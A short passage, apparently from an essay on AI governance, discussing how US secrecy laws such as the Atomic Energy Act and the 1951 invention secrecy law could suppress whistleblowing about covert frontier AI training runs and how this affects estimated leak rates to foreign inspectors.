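Secrecy law could also narrow the gap between the two countries. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even at a private company. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this rule was constitutional. A 1951 law also lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. If Congress applied similar rules to frontier training, an engineer in San Francisco who told a foreign inspector about a covert government run could go to prison too.

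That engineer would still have options that an engineer in Beijing lacks, including members of Congress from the opposing party, independent courts and newspapers that might publish the story. But a foreign government would hear about the run only if one of them made it public. For a classified American run, 1 per cent would probably be much too high an estimate of the leak rate.
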